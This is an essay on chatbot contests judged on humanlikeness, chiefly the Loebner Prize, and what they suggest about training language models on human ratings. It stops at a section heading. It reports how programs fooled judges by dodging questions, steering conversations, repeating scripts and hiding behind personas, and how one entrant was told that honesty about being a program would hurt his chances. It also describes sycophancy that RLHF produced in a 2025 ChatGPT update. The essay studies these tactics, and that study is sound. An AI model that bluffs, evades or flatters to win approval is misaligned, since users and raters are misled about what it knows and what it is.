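# What chatbot contests judged on humanlikeness show about training AI on human approval

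## How the contests worked and how models are trained on ratings

A humanlikeness contest ranks computer programs by how human they seem to the people who talk to them. The best known, the Loebner Prize, ran every year from 1991 to 2019. For most of that time, judges typed messages to hidden partners, some programs and some people, and the program that seemed most human won. Hobbyists and small companies wrote most of the entries.

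Human verdicts also partly shape the behaviour of large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals. Developers show people pairs of answers from a model, ask which is better, and adjust the model towards the kind of answer people choose. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Both the contests and the training use human ratings, meaning any verdict, ranking, score or thumbs-up from a person that decides which program or answer ranks higher.

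### Turing's imitation game

The contests go back to a thought experiment in Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing, a British mathematician, found the question "Can machines think?" too vague to answer and replaced it with a parlour game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room, knowing them only as X and Y, and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

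Later versions dropped the man and the woman. In what people now call a Turing test, a judge converses by text with hidden partners and must say which is human and which is a machine.

Turing chose typed messages so that looks and voice would not count, and he allowed questions on any subject. In his sample questions, the interrogator asks for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. Turing considered whether a machine might do best by some strategy other than behaving like a person, but he thought this unlikely to matter much. He assumed that the best strategy was to give the answers a person would naturally give. Much of the contest record is about entrants who found other strategies.

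In the paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits (some 125 megabytes) would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. The machine would therefore fool the interrogator at least 30% of the time. This was only a guess about the year 2000, but journalists and contest organisers have often treated it as a pass mark, as the BBC's *The hobbyists competing to make AI human* did in 2019. Turing's standard for the game itself was stricter, since it compared how often the interrogator erred with and without a machine.

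Language models have since gone well past Turing's forecast. In 2026 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen published a test in which each interrogator chatted for five minutes with a person and a program side by side. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when the researchers had instructed it to play a particular character. Without those instructions they picked it 36% of the time, which still meets the forecast. ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's own words into questions, was picked 23% of the time.

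### The Loebner Prize

Hugh Loebner, who had a doctorate in sociology and ran a New Jersey manufacturing firm, created the Loebner Prize in 1989, according to Salon's *Artificial stupidity*. The first program to pass a "full" Turing test would win a gold medal and $100,000, and the first to pass a more limited test would win a silver medal and $25,000. No program ever won either. The best program entered each year won a bronze medal and about $2,000. Loebner insisted that the contest be held every year and always have a winner, however weak the field.

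The Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies in Massachusetts organised the first contest, which took place on 8 November 1991 at the Computer Museum in Boston. The philosopher Daniel Dennett chaired the prize committee, and ELIZA's author, Joseph Weizenbaum, sat on it. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber, who served as a referee, described the day in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994). Six programs took part. The committee had planned for four confederates, the hidden humans who take part alongside the programs, but rented computers failed and only two could take part. The committee found ten judges through a newspaper advertisement and chose them because they had no special expertise in computer science. Each judge was supposed to talk to each partner for about fifteen minutes, but after nearly two hours of repairs the committee cut this to about seven to suit the press's deadlines.

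Turing's game ends in a single right or wrong answer, which does not pick a winner from six programs. So the committee asked each judge to list the letters of all eight terminals from least to most human, then draw a line through the list to separate the supposed machines on the left from the supposed humans on the right. If the order was B, A, E, D, C, F, H, G and the line fell after C, the judge was taking F, H and G for people. Only the order counted towards the prize, and the committee collected the line for information. By Shieber's account, the prize went to the program with the best average rank, but Jason Hutchens, who won the 1996 contest, gives the median rank instead in *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* (1997).

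On average, the judges ranked both confederates above all six programs. But in eight of the ten judges' sixty verdicts on programs, the judge classed the program as human. Five of those eight verdicts went to the winner, Joseph Weintraub's program, whose declared topic was "whimsical conversation". Contest reports call mistaking a program for a human the ELIZA effect, a name also used for people's general readiness to read understanding into a program's simple output. Mistaking a hidden human for a machine is called the confederate effect. Three judges did this the same afternoon, when they classed a confederate who knew a great deal about Shakespeare as a computer.

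A flaw in the line makes these counts slightly uncertain. The committee had told the judges that at least two of their partners were human. Equipment failure then cut the confederates to exactly two, so a judge who mistook one of them for a machine had to call a program human to reach two. Shieber thought this might account for one or two of the eight errors. Robert Epstein, the contest's director, conceded that it could have forced two.

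The committee knew that no program of the time could pass as human under open questioning, so it added two rules to give the entrants a chance. Each entrant or confederate picked one topic in advance, and judges had to keep to it. Judges also had to talk naturally, without "trickery or guile". Shieber recalled that the committee and referees spent some time discussing what this meant, and that someone suggested allowing whatever one might say to a stranger in the next seat on an aeroplane. On the topic of Washington, a judge could ask about the city's zoos but not whether Washington was bigger than a breadbox. The rules were still in force at the third contest. Education Week (1994) reported that its topics included abortion, custom cars, cooking, martial arts and pets, and that referees walked the room to monitor the conversations.

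In 1995 the organisers dropped the limits, so judges could raise any subject, ask trick questions or type gibberish. Hutchens wrote that the programs did considerably worse than in earlier years. The contest kept its open format from then on, though conversations lasted five minutes in some years and up to twenty-five in others. In the last years of that format, four judges each held a series of twenty-five-minute conversations with a program and a person side by side. A program had to fool at least half the judges to win more than the annual award, and none did.

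Loebner died in 2016 and the money for the prize ran out. *Loebner Prize 2019 (unofficial announcement from organiser)* (2019), a forum post, called the traditional contest unsustainable. The contest had been held at Bletchley Park since 2014, and too few members of the public saw it there for sponsors to take an interest. In September 2019 the prize was held for the last time, as a four-day public exhibition at Swansea University. Visitors, many of them schoolchildren, replaced the panel of judges, and there were no confederates, so everybody knew they were talking to machines. AISB (2019), the British AI society that ran the event, counted 17 chatbots and more than 300 visitors.

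The main contests and winners:

- 1991, Boston: Joseph Weintraub with PC Therapist, which won again in 1992, 1993 and 1995
- 1994: Thomas Whalen with TIPS, in the last contest with restricted topics
- 1996: Jason Hutchens with HeX
- 1997: David Levy with Converse; Levy won again in 2009 with Do-Much-More
- 1998 and 1999: Robby Garner with Albert One
- 2000, 2001 and 2004: Richard Wallace with A.L.I.C.E.
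- 2005 and 2006: Rollo Carpenter with George and Joan, two versions of Jabberwacky
- 2008, Reading: Fred Roberts with Elbot, which fooled three of twelve judges
- 2010, 2011, 2014 and 2015: Bruce Wilcox with Suzette, Rosette and (twice) Rose
- 2013 and 2016 to 2019: Steve Worswick with Mitsuku
- 2014, Royal Society, London (a separate contest): Eugene Goostman, which 33% of judges took for human

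### How people's ratings train a language model

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. This gives it knowledge and fluency but does not make it helpful in conversation, so developers train it further on example answers to typical requests, many of which people have written for this purpose. RLHF usually comes next. OpenAI made this three-step method widely known with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

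First, a rater (someone who scores model answers for training) sees a request and two replies to it, and marks the one that seems better. If the request is for an opinion on a poem, one reply might praise the poem warmly while the other points out that the second verse does not scan. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that people give inconsistent scores, and that comparing two answers at a time is a way round this. The Boston committee also had its judges rank the programs. Both methods always produce a winner, so a rater who prefers one of two poor answers is still telling the developers to make more like it.

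Second, the developers train a reward model on the raters' comparisons. This is another language model, which takes in a request and an answer and outputs a single number. They train it until it tends to give the higher number to the answer the raters preferred. People are slow and expensive, but the reward model can score any number of new answers in their place. It learns only from the raters' choices, though, and has no separate information about whether an answer was true.

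Third, the developers train the language model to score well. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the language model slightly to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. A model can develop odd habits that happen to score well, so developers commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. *OpenRLHF* (2024), a paper on software for this kind of training, includes the penalty in its description of the classic method. Developers can also repeat the process, collecting new comparisons of the improved model's answers and using them to update the reward model.

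Raters' preferences are rarely the only influence on a finished model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes combining many reward signals, including ones for whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves. In an April 2025 update, OpenAI tried a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

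### Sycophancy, manipulation and Goodhart's law

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear, at the expense of accuracy or their interests. For example, someone might tell a friend that his plan for a café sounds wonderful, despite seeing that the rent will use up all the revenue. Flattery is the obvious form, but OpenAI used the word for a model that also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions.

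Manipulation means influencing people by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses rather than by giving them good reasons. An estate agent who invents a rival bidder to hurry a nervous buyer is manipulating them. Manipulation can overlap with sycophancy, as when someone flatters an employer to get a loan. But a sycophant may only want approval, and someone can manipulate people while being unpleasant to them.

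Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops tracking what it was meant to measure once it becomes a target. Suppose a call centre notices that its best staff finish calls quickly, and starts paying a bonus for short calls. Calls get shorter because staff begin to hang up on customers with difficult problems, so call length is no longer a fair sign of good service.

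### From the judge's question to the rater's

The Loebner Prize looks like a case of Goodhart's law. Turing proposed skill at the imitation game as a sign of thought, but once Loebner offered money for it, entrants looked for the easiest way to win over the judges. After the first contest, Shieber complained that the test rewarded "cheap tricks" such as parrying questions and making random typing errors. RLHF also optimizes for people's verdicts, using far more computing power. A judge in Boston had seven minutes and a screen of text, while a rater compares two answers, often with no practical way to check their claims. If both processes select what pleases a person with limited time and evidence, does the contests' record predict what RLHF will produce?

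The main reason for doubt is that contest judges decide whether they are talking to a human, while raters decide which answer is better. A misspelt word may make a program seem more human to a judge but lower its score from a rater. An evasive reply can pass for human moodiness in a contest, but a rater who wanted to know how to unblock a sink will mark it down. Charm could work on both judges and raters. Judges also have more reason to be suspicious, because they know that some of their partners are machines posing as people. Each tactic therefore needs to be examined separately, starting with how it affected judges.

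## Dodging questions and steering the conversation

No program in the Loebner Prize could understand everything the judges typed, but every program had to reply. Many entrants therefore wrote replies that hid what their programs didn't understand. At the 2001 contest, a judge asked one program whether it knew what a non sequitur was (a reply that does not follow from what was said). The program replied that it did but would not tell, because this was a "trade secret". The International Herald Tribune (2001) described this sort of coyness as a clever way of conceding gaps in the programming.

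Such dodges need very little code. Michael Mauldin's Julia, which competed in the early contests, had a routine for people who asked whether it was a robot. Foner's *A peek at Julia's implementation* prints the version from Colin, a program that shared the code. It checks each message against about two dozen patterns, such as "are", "you" and "robot" in that order, with any text between them. If one matches, the program picks an equivocal answer more or less at random. Julia dodged other awkward questions too. When Foner asked repeatedly who had written it, it replied "Why do you ask?", "I don't remember" and "That information is restricted" before giving a nickname. Once, when it couldn't handle a player's request, Julia asked the player to repeat the message, saying it had scrolled off the screen. When it had no other reply, it often talked about ice hockey.

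### How HeX chose its replies

Hutchens gives the fullest account of how a programmer learned to write dodges. He allowed himself one month, February 1996, to build HeX, while his rivals had spent years on their programs. He reasoned that if a month's work could beat them, something was wrong with the contest.

He began by collecting the transcripts of all the earlier contests to find out what judges typed. Judges often sent several sentences at once, so HeX dealt with each sentence separately. They almost always ended a question with a question mark. Most questions began with a word like "what", "where" or "why", and the others with one of twenty verbs. A program could therefore find the subject of a question by its position and insert it into a ready-made sentence without processing its meaning.

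The transcripts also showed him what gave programs away. The biggest giveaway, he decided, was repeating a reply word for word. He also thought that long replies seemed more human than curt ones. He gave no counts for either finding, but he built HeX around the first, so that it would not use a stored reply twice. This is why the program needed so many fallbacks. For each sentence it went through the following steps:

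1. Search the sentence for keywords, and give a stored reply if a suitable one is still unused.
2. Check for tricks that judges commonly played, such as sums and nonsense words, and answer with a joke.
3. Generate a sentence with a module called MegaHAL, and use it only if it passes certain tests, such as containing at least two keywords.
4. Hand the judge's words back in one of hundreds of templates.
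5. Once there is a reply, sometimes add a new subject, always one for which the program has stored replies.
6. If the judge has typed nothing, make a joke about the silence.
7. If there is still no reply, accuse the judge of bad grammar or something of the kind.
8. If the accusations have run out too, send whatever MegaHAL produces.

Hutchens gives the example of a judge who types "What is a glooble?" HeX has no stored reply about gloobles, so the first step fails. The second step may catch "glooble" as a nonsense word and reply with a joke. If it doesn't, MegaHAL generates a reply, but the question hardly contains two keywords to build a sentence around, so HeX is likely to reject the result. At the fourth step, HeX puts "a glooble" into a template and produces "I don't know what a glooble is", which a person might well type. It might then add a question about a subject it is prepared for,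 and the judge may never come back to gloobles.

A sample conversation that Hutchens published shows the steps working together. The user typed that he cared, and then asked where HeX came from. HeX used a template to reply to the first sentence, "Wow - you care? Me too!", and answered the second with stored text about Perth in Western Australia. The stored text included a complaint about the cold, and the conversation turned to the weather. Later the user asked what HeX did. HeX replied, "Well, I know what I do, but I refuse to tell you!" When the user asked why, HeX asked whether there had to be a reason.

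HeX won the April 1996 contest, though its templates did not always fit. Saygın's (1999) master's thesis, *Turing Test and Conversation*, reprinted an exchange from that contest in which HeX asked a judge what he or she did for a living. The answer began "I think". HeX wondered whether the judge thought sometimes and added that it was starting to feel like the judge itself, to which the judge replied "HUh?"

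### MegaHAL and the most surprising reply

Hutchens had written MegaHAL, the module in the third and eighth steps, as a toy to produce babble before he knew of the contest. It used a Markov chain, a table of which words follow which in a body of text and how often. After "the cat", for example, "sat" might have a high probability and "sang" a low one. The program picked each word according to these probabilities. To make the result look like an answer, it favoured sentences containing keywords from the user's message, with swaps such as "you" to "me". Hutchens trained it partly on transcripts of earlier Loebner contests and entered it in 1996 as a separate program, expecting it to come last.

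He entered a more elaborate version in 1998. As Hutchens explained in *how megahal works*, this one had two tables, one for predicting what came next and one for predicting what came before. It took a keyword from the judge's message and built a sentence outwards from it in both directions. It could make hundreds of candidate sentences a second, and it sent the one whose keywords were the most surprising. The measure of surprise was the standard one from information theory:

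I(w|s) = −log₂ P(w|s)

P(w|s) is the probability the table gives the word w after the sequence s. A word with a probability of one half scores 1, and a word with a probability of one in a thousand scores about 10. Choosing the highest score dealt with repetition by helping to keep the replies original, but it did not make them true or sensible.

Hundreds of people a day talked to MegaHAL on the web. Hutchens wrote that it mostly produced gibberish, but that now and then a reply happened to fit, and people remembered those replies. One user predicted that the program would grow into a person of average intellect.

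### Why "I don't know" lost

Hutchens had also read an account by Thomas Whalen, whose program TIPS lost to Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist in 1995, the first year of open questioning. TIPS played an office cleaner who was afraid of losing his job, and it did well when judges asked about that. When it had no answer, it usually said so.

According to Hutchens, Whalen drew four lessons from losing. The judges, mostly computer journalists that year, were trying to expose the programs and typed things nobody would say to a stranger. They preferred their own topics to the program's. They agreed that TIPS had the best-defined personality but did not count this as a sign of intelligence. They also tolerated non sequiturs much more readily than "I don't know". Whalen would not use non sequiturs and believed this was why he kept finishing behind Weintraub.

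The 1995 transcripts in Saygın's thesis show what he meant. One judge asked TIPS what NATO stood for, and it replied "I don't know". The judge asked for Mark Twain's real first name and got "Huh?", then asked what "huh" meant and got "Beats me". After that the judge typed the program's phrases back at it, and TIPS replied "What do you mean?", "What?" and, again, "I don't know".

PC Therapist, which won the contest, made less sense but had more to offer. A judge who was a strict vegetarian asked what it had eaten for dinner the day before. Its reply misquoted the question, gave the time as 7:83 p.m. and included a joke about a man so narrow-minded that he could see through a keyhole with both eyes. When the judge repeated the question, the program replied with a question about what a woman wants.

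Whalen's explanation is plausible, but his program also kept repeating the same few phrases, and Hutchens had singled out repetition as the worst giveaway. Judges may have minded hearing "I don't know" repeatedly more than the admission itself. A person who had never heard of NATO would probably have said something about it or asked why the judge wanted to know.

Saygın's own survey gives some independent evidence. She showed two groups of people short extracts from conversations with programs and asked them, among other things, whether the computer's part seemed human. Only one group knew from the start that computers were involved. About 80% of each group disagreed that the computer seemed human in an extract full of irrelevant replies. Most people also found the replies of one of Weintraub's whimsical programs irrelevant, but only 45% of one group and 61% of the other disagreed that it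 seemed human. Opinion split almost evenly on a third program, which gave evasive answers with too little information.

So a non sequitur normally counts against a program, but less so when the program's manner is playful. The extracts also differed in other ways, and the people in the survey were reading finished conversations instead of questioning a program themselves. Still, the result fits what a judge said after the 1991 contest, that PC Therapist had seemed human because it was "weird and funny, in a normal sort of way" (Christian, 2011, *Mind vs. Machine*). In Saygın's survey, some people who did not yet know that computers had taken part blamed the odd replies on drugs or mental illness.

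### Conversation without memory

A dodge works best if nobody refers back to it. Richard Wallace, who wrote A.L.I.C.E., thought people seldom do. He concluded from experience with his program that most casual conversation is "state-less", meaning that each reply depends only on the last remark. "Don't we all" will do as a reply to a complaint about Mondays, whatever the two people were discussing a minute earlier. An exchange of insults works the same way, which helps abusive programs.

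If Wallace was right, a program needs only a large enough stock of remarks and replies, not memory or understanding. A.L.I.C.E. had more than 40,000 entries, compared with about 200 for ELIZA, according to the A.L.I.C.E. Artificial Intelligence Foundation's *History of Alice*. The web had made it possible to collect far more samples of what people type than anyone could in the 1960s. Salon's *Artificial stupidity, Part 2* described A.L.I.C.E. as a machine for producing answers that keep people talking. The program matched the latest message to a stored answer and kept nothing from one exchange to the next.

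A judge can expose this kind of program by asking about something it has just said. In 1995 Robby Garner's FRED remarked that *Star Trek* had almost everything in it. The judge asked whether that included the band Nine Inch Nails, and FRED said yes. When the judge asked which episode, FRED said it could not remember. A forgetful person might have given the same replies. But when the judge asked which *Star Trek* series it was, FRED replied, "No, he was a pirate." A reader argued in a letter to Salon (2003) that expert judges should defeat such programs within a few sentences by asking what they had been talking about. The reader added that even programs with a memory would fail, because nobody could store replies for every possible conversation. Language models avoid that problem by generating each reply from the text of the conversation so far.

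Many judges did not ask such questions. Christian, who took part as a confederate in 2009, read the old transcripts and sorted judges into interrogators, who set word problems and spatial puzzles, and small-talkers, who asked how things were going. Small talk came more naturally to judges without technical training. The contest also encouraged it, much as the first referees had by comparing the conversation to one with a stranger on an aeroplane. Small talk suited the programmers because they could predict many of the questions.

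Wallace's claim about conversation in general is harder to accept. It rests on how people talked to A.L.I.C.E., and anyone who talks to a program with no memory will soon stop referring to earlier remarks. *Return of the Imitation Game* partly supports the claim. It says that people in live chat have no time to construct arguments, so they retrieve stock lines and put them together on the fly. But according to the same article, a person would remember things about a partner on meeting again, which a stateless program cannot do. The claim is most plausible for short, friendly talk between strangers, which many contest conversations were.

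### Keeping hold of the conversation

A program can avoid difficult questions if it keeps the judge busy answering easy ones. David Levy's Converse, which won in 1997, worked this way. In *Human-Computer Conversation*, Wilks and Catizone described the hunch behind it, that a judge will play along if the program says enough that is interesting or demanding, and will then have fewer chances to ask something that would expose it. They added that a program which never listens will expose itself anyway.

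Converse had scripts for 80 topics and ended its remarks with a question wherever possible. It spoke as Catherine, a magazine editor in New York, and opened by asking whether the judge had seen a news story from the night before about a lesbian couple at a White House party. In the extract that Wilks and Catizone published, it then asked what the judge thought of Bill Clinton and the Whitewater affair, and what would happen next. The extract covers more than ten minutes, during which the judge gave many opinions and asked the program no questions.

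Whalen had found that judges ignored the topics his program, TIPS, raised, yet judges did follow the topics Converse raised. One reason may be that TIPS told its own story, while Converse asked judges for their views on something they had probably heard about. Eugene Goostman later asked judges questions in return, in a similar way.

Saygın compared the transcripts from 1997 and found that Converse gave different judges the same series of remarks whatever they typed. When it asked whether they were still friends of Clinton's, one judge replied "Never was" and another gave a long answer about how few real friends Clinton had. Converse then told both that they really didn't like the guy. Each judge saw only one conversation, so none could notice the repetition that Hutchens had warned against. Hutchens's own new program, SEPO, came second that year, although Saygın thought it handled varied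 questions better than Converse.

The script failed when a judge said something it didn't cover. Christian describes a conversation about the Clintons that went well until the judge said goodbye and asked whether Catherine needed some water before the next round. The program answered "OK, yes on balance" and proposed moving on to something more down to earth. When the judge asked what, it replied "Almost certainly!"

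Cruder programs just used up the time. In 1996, one asked the judge to tell a joke. When the judge declined, the program told one about a dog in a cowboy hat. The judge wrote that it wasn't funny, and by the time the program started another, three minutes had passed. Hutchens came across an earlier entrant whose program typed so slowly that a judge could ask only one or two questions in a session.

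### The program that was going to be honest

Mohan Embar, a software consultant, planned to avoid such tricks. Embar's *My Loebner Prize Contest 2008 Reflections*, on the website of the program Chip Vivant, describes how the plan went wrong.

Embar had read years of transcripts and noticed that programs usually responded to difficult questions by changing the subject or saying something cute. But the 2007 rules included sample screening questions that required real answers. They covered the time, what a hammer is for, and whether a grape is larger than a grapefruit. To test memory, the judge would mention a friend called Harry who liked tennis, then ask what game Harry liked. Embar tried several well-known chatbots online, and none could work out whether an orange was bigger than the moon.

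Embar planned for Chip Vivant to answer the screening questions, say openly that it was a program and tell judges what it could do. He expected judges to prefer a program with some real ability, since none would fool a careful judge. Inventing a childhood and career would also waste effort, because every invented fact would lead to another question.

Before finishing Chip Vivant, Embar asked on the entrants' mailing list whether honesty would count against it. The main organiser replied that honesty would not necessarily disqualify the program but would probably hurt its chances a great deal. Hugh Loebner called it a "show stopper" in a Turing test and asked what the purpose was. To be safe, Embar made the program humorously evasive about what it was.

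Embar spent most of the five months before the deadline on the program's reasoning. He connected the program to dictionaries, an encyclopedia and a system for drawing inferences. OpenCyc, a large database of common-sense facts, had nothing on whether an orange was bigger than the moon, so Embar and his wife made a list of the sizes of things. He added a few canned replies to questions like "How are you?", and more as friends tried the program and said things that were easy to write replies for.

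Embar called the first round of judging a "bloodbath". Judges asked for Chip Vivant's favourite sport and favourite colour. When the program couldn't process their questions, it prompted them to type "What can you do?" and then gave a long list of its abilities, which they ignored or resented. Only two judges seemed to grasp what the program was for. It also had bugs, and would report that it had memorised a fact and then fail to recall it. Embar responded by adding canned replies "shovelful after shovelful". His wife, who thought these replies were what made the program fun, now wrote many of them.

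Chip Vivant missed the 2008 final, and Embar could not tell whether the bugs were to blame or the program was less entertaining than the others. It won the Loebner Prize in 2012. The *Reflections* date from 2008, apart from a note added in 2011, so they do not cover what had changed by 2012. The win could have come as much from the canned replies as from the reasoning.

### Did the judges cause the evasion?

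Hutchens, Whalen and Embar all described judges whose behaviour rewarded evasion, but they were explaining their own results, and each had an argument to make. Whalen had lost, and Hutchens had set out to discredit the contest. None of them could compare how the same program did with and without evasion.

Entrants also got little feedback. Rollo Carpenter, the winner in 2006, told MIT Technology Review for *How to be human* (2006) that entrants got none and so could not learn why they had failed. Embar made the same complaint in 2008, but withdrew it in the 2011 note because a document with useful comments had arrived later. Entrants mostly had to guess from the transcripts and rankings which replies had helped.

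Chatbots were also evading questions long before the contest existed. ELIZA did so in the 1960s, with no prize to win. Mark Humphrys, who wrote his own chatbot in the 1980s, explained that the role of therapist suited ELIZA because the patient keeps the conversation going and the program never has to deal with what the patient says. Julia's excuses in Foner's account come from a multiplayer text game, where nobody was ranking the program. Programs that could not understand language had to evade questions wherever people talked to them. Even Embar's decision to make the program evasive about its identity followed advice from the organiser and Loebner, before any judge had seen it.

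The judges could favour one way of failing over another. TIPS admitted ignorance, while PC Therapist changed the subject with a joke, and the 1995 judges put PC Therapist first. Embar's program listed what it could do, but judges wanted to know its favourite colour. This part of the record is the most directly relevant to language models. They can answer most of the questions that defeated HeX, so dodging is much less necessary. But when a model can't answer a question, a rater may still have to choose between a response that admits this and a livelier one with no basis.

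Whether dodging a question works depends partly on how people judge the answers. In the selection round for the 2018 final, each program answered a set list of questions and received a score for every answer. *AISB Loebner Prize 2018 Finalist Selection Transcripts* (Martin, 2018) shows that a program called Aidan replied "really, tell me more" when asked whether it consented to the recording of the conversation. That reply might have passed for friendliness in an open chat, but here it scored 0, while Aidan's reply to "Good afternoon" had scored 2.

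## Personas that excuse a program's failures

Aidan's "really, tell me more" scored nothing because it did not answer the question. A judge who believed Aidan was a therapist might have accepted it. Many entrants gave their programs a persona, an invented character with an age, a history and a manner of speaking. The most useful personas make a program's typical failures look like the character's traits. A child, for instance, may know very little, and a foreigner may misunderstand a simple question. The judge still notices the failure but has a human explanation for it.

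ELIZA's role as a psychotherapist excused its lack of knowledge. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) pointed out that a program conducting a psychiatric interview doesn't need to store information about the real world. A therapist can ask a patient to say more about her brother without knowing anything about him. The patient assumes the question has a purpose and credits the therapist with knowledge and insight. Weizenbaum expected people to read much of this into ELIZA's replies, but not to defend the illusion "against all odds".

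### PARRY, the simulated paranoid patient

PARRY played the patient in a psychiatric interview. Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford University, built it with colleagues to test a theory that paranoid thinking is a defence against humiliation. *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients...* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) describes how the 1971 version worked.

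The interviewer typed a sentence in ordinary English, and PARRY checked it against stored patterns to class it as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. Insults, threats and prying questions about the patient's sex life were classed as malevolent. PARRY kept running levels of fear, anger and mistrust. Insults raised anger, threats raised fear, and both raised mistrust. Friendly and neutral remarks lowered all three. The program then picked a ready-made reply to suit the remark, the topic and the three levels. If anger was high, it might reply "Do you know what you are doing?"

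When PARRY recognised nothing in a sentence, it asked what the interviewer meant, carried on with its own topic or started a new one. Such replies would seem evasive or confused from most people, but psychiatrists expect them from a paranoid patient.

Eight psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a real patient by teletype, without knowing that one of the two might be a program. They rated every reply for paranoia and explained their ratings aloud to a colleague of Colby's, who recorded the explanations. *Validation* (1974), a draft chapter of Colby's book on PARRY, prints some of these comments. One psychiatrist asked whether the patient had been actively trying to avoid the underworld, and PARRY replied that no one had any power over gangsters. The psychiatrist recognised this as a non sequitur, but thought the patient might have become too defensive to answer directly. Earlier, when the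 same psychiatrist had asked "How do you mean?" and PARRY had replied "Shouldn't I be?", the psychiatrist found fault with the question, remarking that it "didn't work too well".

One of Colby's colleagues corrected the spelling in each message before it reached PARRY, because small errors could prevent the program from recognising a sentence.

Colby and Hilf then sent pairs of interview transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists and asked which interview in each pair was with a program. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right and 20 were wrong. The researchers repeated the test with 100 computer scientists, who might be better at recognising a program. Of the 67 who replied, 32 were right and 35 were wrong. Both groups did about as well as chance.

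However, these people were reading interviews by psychiatrists who had been trying to diagnose a patient, not to expose a machine. Colby and Hilf conceded that PARRY would fail if experts in both psychiatry and computing could ask the questions themselves. Colby later reported a test in which ten psychiatrists interviewed both PARRY and a patient. Five correctly identified the program, but ten people are too few to support a strong conclusion.

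### Random replies and an unplugged typewriter

*Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes* (Colby and Hilf, 1973) reports an experiment with RANDOM-PARRY, a version of PARRY that ignored what the interviewer said and picked at random from the program's stock of replies. Two psychiatrists interviewed it. The researchers paired the transcripts with interviews of real patients and sent them to 200 psychiatrists. Of the 69 who said which transcript came from the machine, 34 were right and 35 were wrong.

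The psychiatrists also rated the replies on scales from 0 to 9. For "thought disorder", meaning disorganised or illogical thinking, they gave the random version an average of 5.94 and the patients 2.99. They could tell its replies made less sense, yet as a group did no better than chance at identifying the machine. They seem to have taken the incoherence as a sign of more serious illness.

This is strong evidence that a persona can excuse failure, because nothing in RANDOM-PARRY connected a reply to the question before it. But people had written the replies, many of them about gangsters, crooked gambling and being stared at, so each one still sounded like something a paranoid person might say.

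Some critics thought that PARRY's performance came entirely from these ready-made lines and that Colby's theory added nothing. Colby replied in *Ten Criticisms of PARRY* (1974) that the rules for choosing lines mattered, because the ordinary version had scored 3.78 for thought disorder, much closer to the patients' score. The rules made PARRY a better imitation of a paranoid patient, but they did not affect whether psychiatrists could identify the machine. Colby blamed the test, arguing that over a teletype "almost anything is accepted as being human".

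Weizenbaum mocked the approach in a 1974 letter to a computing journal, which Shieber quotes. Relying on a crude idea of autism, he announced a model of an autistic child that responded "not at all". He added that it had the advantage of running on a typewriter with no computer attached. His point was that a program's resemblance to a persona proves nothing if the persona can account for anything the program does.

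The joke is a little unfair to PARRY as a model of paranoia, because the model could have failed Colby's tests. When psychiatrists rated interviews with patients who were not paranoid, almost every score for paranoia was zero. They also rated a version of PARRY with delusions about the Mafia as more paranoid than a milder version. But Weizenbaum was right about PARRY as an imitation of a human being, because hardly anything it could type, short of a technical fault, would have revealed that it was a program.

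### Whimsy, childhood and a cleaning job

Shieber called the use of such a persona "PARRY's finesse", and thought it was why Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist won the first Loebner Prize. Five judges took the program for human, and three of them also ranked it above at least one of the two confederates. Shieber objected that its topic, "whimsical conversation", was really a style, and that in practice it meant a string of non sequiturs. He concluded that no performance could count against the program, since nonsense fit the topic and a judge could credit any apt reply as wit.

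One judge told PC Therapist it had been a long day and asked for a joke to lift the clouds. The program's reply began with the old line that everybody talks about the weather but nobody does anything about it. Next came a question about why the judge needed to tell it "now you think you're ready for some fun", and then a long groan. The word "weather" or "clouds" probably triggered the first sentence, and the second was the judge's remark with the pronouns swapped. When the judge accused it of being difficult, the program swapped the pronouns badly and produced a sentence ending in "aren't i?"

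At the press conference, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish and waiting for the program to repeat it later, but the contest's ban on trickery would have forbidden this. Shieber still thought Weintraub had found a loophole and deserved to win.

The label may have mattered less than Shieber believed, since Weintraub won again in 1992 under the topic "men vs. women" and in 1995 with no set topic. But he had only two rival programs in 1992, and a program could win without fooling anyone, so these wins do not show whether PC Therapist would have received five "human" verdicts in 1991 under a more ordinary topic.

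Two of the other three mistaken verdicts that year went to Colby's own program, which talked about problems in relationships. The last went to a simulated seven-year-old whose topic was second-grade school. Shieber asked who could fail to give a child of seven the benefit of the doubt. The persona might explain the program's limited knowledge, but nine of the ten judges still did not mistake it for a person.

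A persona can also protect a program by limiting what people ask, since few people would ask a small child about burgundy. The contest's topics had the same effect, which is why Douglas Lenat, who was building a huge database of common-sense facts, dismissed the contest. He told Zimmer (1992), writing for *Discover*, that restricting the questions makes it harder to tell whether something is intelligent.

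In 1995, judges could ask Thomas Whalen's program TIPS, which played an office cleaner, about anything. A cleaner might well not know Mark Twain's real name, so the persona excused the program's ignorance, but answering "I don't know" added nothing to the character. When the programs playing the paranoid patient and the whimsical talker failed to understand, the patient became suspicious and the talker made a joke, which people could interpret as personality.

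### Eugene Goostman at the Royal Society

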